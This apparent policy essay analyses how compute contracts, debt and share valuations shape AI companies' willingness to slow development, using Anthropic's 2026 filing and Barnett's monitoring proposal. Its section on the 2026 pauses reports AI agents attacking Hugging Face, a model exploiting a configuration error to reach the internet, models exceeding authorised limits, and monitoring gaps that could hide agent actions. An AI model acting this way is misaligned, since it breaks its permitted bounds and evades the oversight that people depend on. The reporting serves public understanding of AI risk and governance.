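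The people who run the safeguards then have jobs to defend, and customers may come to rely on the safeguards. A law or an investor that makes a company build safeguards early can deliberately create this group of supporters, much as the nuclear executive hoped to do with concrete. Such spending makes a company more likely to release a model carefully, but it may also make the company less likely to give the model up, because safeguards built for one product, like the model itself, lose most of their value if the product never goes on sale.

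## What AI companies would lose by slowing down, and what they did in 2026

An AI company that stopped would have to write off some safeguards, but mainly computing, which companies order years ahead. Computing here means the chips, buildings and electricity a company needs to train models and run them for customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, so we can compare what they stood to lose with what they did.

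### Money spent and money promised

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it had signed contracts to pay far more than it had raised. It described them on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the American public.

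Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank, and outside estimates differ. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two. Reuters, using an earlier confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or due regardless of use. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding up deals with very different terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the deals one by one, which shows how much the size of Anthropic's commitment depends on its right to exit them.

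| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
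| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In a few cases; pays only for what it receives |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda misses deadlines |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and other suppliers of its chips (further capacity) | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–31 | Not stated |
| AMD | Over $20 billion, not fixed | First delivery 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

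A contract's headline value is a poor guide to the cost of leaving it. The first five contracts total about $475 billion, and Anthropic can leave them only in narrow circumstances. The SpaceXAI deal looks larger than Google's, but from early 2027 Anthropic could end it by paying for 90 more days, or roughly $9 billion at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

Congress could have saved most of the unpaid balances on the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal by breaking the contracts, but Anthropic can't do that with its firm computing contracts. If it must pay for the computing even when it doesn't use it, stopping saves none of that money, and the unpaid bill should affect the decision no more than money already spent. The only extra cost of continuing is other spending, such as salaries. So a company that has paid for little so far can face the same choice as the owner of a nearly finished plant.

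Anthropic might recover some of its computing costs by subletting the capacity, if its contracts allow that. This would work best if only Anthropic stopped, because its rivals want more computing capacity. If every company had to stop, few would want to rent it.

Anthropic's computing bills will soon be large compared with its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

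Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. It also warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning shows that the company has bought computing in advance and now needs growth to pay for it, which would be true even if it had no rivals. It doesn't show that managers expect trouble, since lawyers list every conceivable danger in such a document.

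### Who has lent the money

If Anthropic stopped paying, others would bear much of the loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to one part of the company's expansion. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and must then cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for five data centres, and Google backs part of the rent.

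Broadcom and Google support this borrowing because they profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips. The arrangement gives them a reason to oppose restraint, because each would lose a customer and might have to pay its debts.

Large cloud companies carry most of the wider financial burden. They spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and will spend roughly double that in 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates in a Brookings paper quoted by Mint that this spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic generally lack comparable credit, so outside investors depend on the larger companies.

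Published debt figures understate these obligations. The BIS, an institution owned by central banks, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a cloud company signs a long lease. Most of the debt stays off the cloud company's balance sheet, even though its rent repays that debt. The bond investor PIMCO (2026) found from company filings that the large cloud companies had $822 billion of future lease payments not yet on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

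Private credit funds, insurers and pension funds hold much of this debt. Columbia Business School reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that AI infrastructure spending could average about 2.8 per cent of GDP during the expansion, a larger share than railways took at their peak. A weapons contractor builds a constituency by employing workers in many districts, but lending can create one among people who have never seen a data centre. A government that halted AI would have to consider the effect on these people's savings, which raises K for ministers as well as for the companies.

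### Credit tightens in the autumn

Investors became much less willing to lend in the last months of 2026. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis of 2 December, found that the extra interest borrowers pay above the safest bonds had risen over three months by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects but only 0.18 points for major cloud companies. Oracle, whose debts far exceed the cash it generates, paid 1.78 points more. Four bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, yielded about 17.5 per cent, and the company said it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027.

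Epoch AI had concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. The selloff weakens that conclusion for smaller builders, but AI-related borrowing had still passed $500 billion for the year by December. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in a single week, even though more than 30 people involved in such deals all said raising money had become harder. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, the bond manager Brill (2026) thinks credit may determine the pace of AI.

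Expensive credit restrains new projects, but it can make existing ones harder to leave. Bloomberg found that investors were particularly worried about customers' rights to cancel. One hedge fund turned down a data-centre deal because the customer could withdraw if the project was more than three months late. If lenders insist on contracts without such rights, future data centres will cost more to exit than earlier ones, and a company that wants to be able to stop will have to pay more to borrow.

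### Expectations in the share price

Shareholders have also paid for growth that has not happened yet. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion when it filed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If a company with the same sales but no prospect of better models would be worth ten times its revenue, a permanent cap on training would reduce Anthropic's value by about $830 billion, more than the firm contracts in the table.

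This expected profit is a future benefit that companies would give up by showing restraint, not a past investment. But once people hold shares at that price, they have an investment to defend. The offering could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and its buyers would join the employees and earlier investors who would lose from a cap.

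Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would have little power to prevent a slowdown. Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the company's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters. The founders could accept restraint over other shareholders' objections, though doing so would make later fundraising harder and cost them much of their wealth.

### Which restraint strands which asset

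A stranded asset is something bought for a capability that loses most of its value if the capability is restrained. Whether a data centre becomes one depends on the kind of restraint. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 per cent of it served paying customers. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. (Kahn's higher figure of $9.7 billion for research computing probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.)

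In a simplified example, a company must pay 100 a year for computing, no matter what it does. It uses 30 of this to serve customers, who pay it 150, and 70 for training and research. That leaves 50 before other costs. The income of 5 for each 1 spent on computing to serve customers is a cautious assumption, since Anthropic earned almost 7.

Suppose a cap on training stops 50 of the 70 units of research computing. The company can use 20 of the 50 to serve extra customers, who pay only 2 per unit, and the other 30 sit idle. If the cap applies to every company, existing customers have no better model to move to and keep paying as before. If it applies to this company alone, they move to rivals with newer models, and every unit of serving earns half as much. The table also shows a three-month delay to one company's next model, assumed to cost it a fifth of a quarter's revenue, and a rule that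 halves the use of all models.

| Restraint, for one year | Idle computing | Revenue minus computing bill | What loses most value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | Nothing |
| Cap on training, every company | 30 | 90 | Plans for better models |
| Cap on training, this company alone | 30 | −5 | Its current models |
| Release three months late, this company alone | 0 | 42.5 | The new model's lead |
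| Use of all models halved | 0 | −25 | Serving capacity |
| No new data centres | 0 | 50 | Half-built sites and power connections |

The company has more cash in the first year of a common cap than without one. It would still object, because it trains models expecting them to earn more later, but its loss would be mostly future earnings it hopes for. Its equipment remains useful because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Anthropic calls its computing "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says demand exceeds what it can supply.

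Competition matters more than the contracts in this example. A cap on this company alone leaves it 95 worse off than a cap on everyone. The contracts cost it 30 under either cap, because without them it could stop renting the idle computing. The contracts could matter more under other assumptions, particularly if customers did not want the extra capacity.

A limit on use is much more damaging. The 15 units it frees can move to research, but research earns nothing until somebody can use the results. If the government also capped training, those units would sit idle.

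A halt to new data centres would cost an AI company little at first and might raise the value of the computing it already has. The data centres' developers and their lenders would lose the most, because some customers, like Anthropic under its Nscale contract, pay only when they receive the computing, and a half-built data centre with no power has few other uses.

A company that delays a release mainly loses time in the market. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Many customers would keep using the previous model during a delay, so a six-month delay would not necessarily cost the company 80 per cent of its revenue. But cheap open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so an ageing closed model soon has to compete with them.

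### Barnett on acting before it is too late

The cheapest restraint in the example resembles a proposal by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours strict limits on AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computing. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that could help developers get around the limit. People could continue to use existing models, which Barnett thinks would reduce the economic loss and the political opposition.

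That permission would depend on timing. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett therefore argues that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that could build such a model, governments would have to monitor use as well as training. Restraint would then move from the cheap row of the table towards the expensive one. Governments would still have to monitor use after the model was deleted, because its files fit on an ordinary disk and nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains.

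Better methods would also weaken a limit on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need only 100 after about six years at the slow rate or less than two at the fast one, and 100 chips are easy to hide.

Barnett separates these technical losses of control from political ones. He considers progress in methods and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, the spread of chips and society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and the influence of AI companies reversible. Past investment makes restraint harder mainly by increasing this dependence and influence. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate losses from restraint grow, and data centres built on the assumption of continued progress add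 to them. The companies also become richer and better able to lobby, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI.

If a commitment trap delays restraint for long enough, the knowledge and the chips may spread so widely that governments can no longer impose restraint, even if they decide to accept the loss. Barnett recommends selling access to computing over the internet, which keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can watch. That would make restraint easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate the stakes in a few rich companies, which can organise opposition more easily than thousands of small owners.

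He makes a stronger case for the direction of these changes than for their speed. He accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure when a model becomes too dangerous. He also notes that job losses and misuse may turn the public against AI, which would make political restraint easier even as the industry grew.

### Would slower research reduce the spending?

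GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* argues that even if all research stopped, businesses would continue to adopt AI and would need more data centres to run it. On this view, the existing investment is no great obstacle to slower research, because the data centres would still be used.

Anthropic's figures support this for the computing it already has. Its spending on serving customers rose 2.3 times in a year. If that growth continued, serving them would take up all the computing it had in early 2026 after about a year and a half. But the company has ordered much more, and at the same rate, serving customers would take more than three and a half years to reach $103 billion of computing a year. Prices are also falling, and customers might want less if models stopped improving. GlobalCapital is probably right about the first year or two of a research slowdown,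 but less likely to be right about the capacity due later in the decade.

A coordinated slowdown could help companies that are short of money. Each builds partly because the others do, so an agreement might let them all spend less and keep their relative positions, as the 1922 battleship agreement did for navies. Investors have begun to reward caution. UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely* reports that shares in Oracle, Alphabet and some chipmakers had fallen by 25 to 45 per cent from their June highs, while Apple, which stayed out of the spending race, had risen by nearly 20 per cent. Dan Taylor of the investment firm Man Group thought large technology companies could recover their value if they spent with more discipline.

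This benefit depends on how much of the spending is still optional. Meta or Microsoft can cancel a data centre it has not begun, but a slowdown would not release Anthropic from contracts it has already signed. Chipmakers would lose because their sales come from the other companies' spending. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval. The possible gain is also a reason to be wary of companies' motives, since a leading company may sincerely fear the next model and still welcome a rule that stops others from catching up.

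### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

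The September pause covered more work. On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its defences during the pause, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days.

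OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

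OpenAI has not published the cost of either pause, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the scale. Anthropic's training, research and internal computing cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026, so leaving all of it idle for two weeks would have wasted about $460 million. OpenAI may use more computing, but it did not stop everything, and it could have given some of the idle machines other work. A sum of that size is small compared with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

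Shelving a model could cost more. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but decided not to because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, a sum nobody outside the company knows, but it did not give up the investment behind the model. It continued to sell GPT-6 Astra, and by the time Anthropic filed for its share offering, Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2.

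Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did not publish the cost of these measures. It still released two new models in September, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

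There is no sign that these steps led either company to give up a computing contract. Anthropic was buying more computing during the same months. By Tom's Hardware's count, it signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, including leases, between the end of June and its October filing. The companies were willing to interrupt training for days or weeks to fix a specific problem, which is much easier to accept than a cap with no end date.

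### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should control its pace, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

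Others resisted the idea of slowing down. President Trump derided it, and in GlobalCapital's view he preferred the danger of runaway AI to helping China catch up. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The slowdown Amodei called for has had no fixed length and no measurable cost so far, because the steps that would slow anyone down depend on other people. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as confirming that the company would not slow down alone. In the filing, Anthropic described using AI to build better AI as central to its plans and said it would lose to rivals if it failed. It also warned investors, as Yeni Şafak reports, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. These statements are about race pressure,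 and a company with no contracts or debt could have made all of them.

### Money in politics

AI investors and executives have also spent money to influence the rules. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes separate state laws on AI and prefers a light national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law. Barnett cites the fund as an example of the lobbying governments should expect if they try to restrain AI. He also mentions an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-written news site to discredit its critics.

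The AI industry's political spending was tiny compared with the money it had at stake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on computing every two days as the super PAC Leading the Future had at its launch. A company or investor with hundreds of billions of dollars at risk can easily afford to spend far more on politics.

But companies with similar investments have taken different political positions. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards for AI. A cap on training would hurt Anthropic's contracts just as it would hurt OpenAI's. Anthropic may hope for rules that bind its rivals, or its founders may care more about the danger, but in either case the size of its investment cannot explain which side it chose.

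Despite the political spending, Democrats won control of Congress in November, in an election where the AI expansion was an issue. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) predicted that the borrowing might slow but was unlikely to stop.

### Contracts or competition?

The order of events at Anthropic counts against the simplest version of the commitment trap, in which commitments alone decide how willing a company is to slow down. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting chip leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. In February it dropped its pledge to pause, probably before it signed most of the new contracts. Its chief executive called for a slower pace in September, after it had signed them. If the simplest version were right, Anthropic should have sounded less willing to slow down in September than in February.

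The contracts could still have mattered in February, because Anthropic knew it would soon need them. Lenders and suppliers are wary of a customer that has promised to stop when its models become dangerous. A company also gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down together than by pledging to stop alone. Anthropic cites competition as its reason for refusing to slow down alone, and competition explains both decisions more directly. But the contracts give the company a second reason, which would remain if the competition ended.

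Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract offers a small test of that second reason's strength. From early 2027 Anthropic can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so a high exit cost will no longer be a good explanation for keeping it. Anthropic would still have a sound reason to keep it if it slowed its research but needed the chips for customers.
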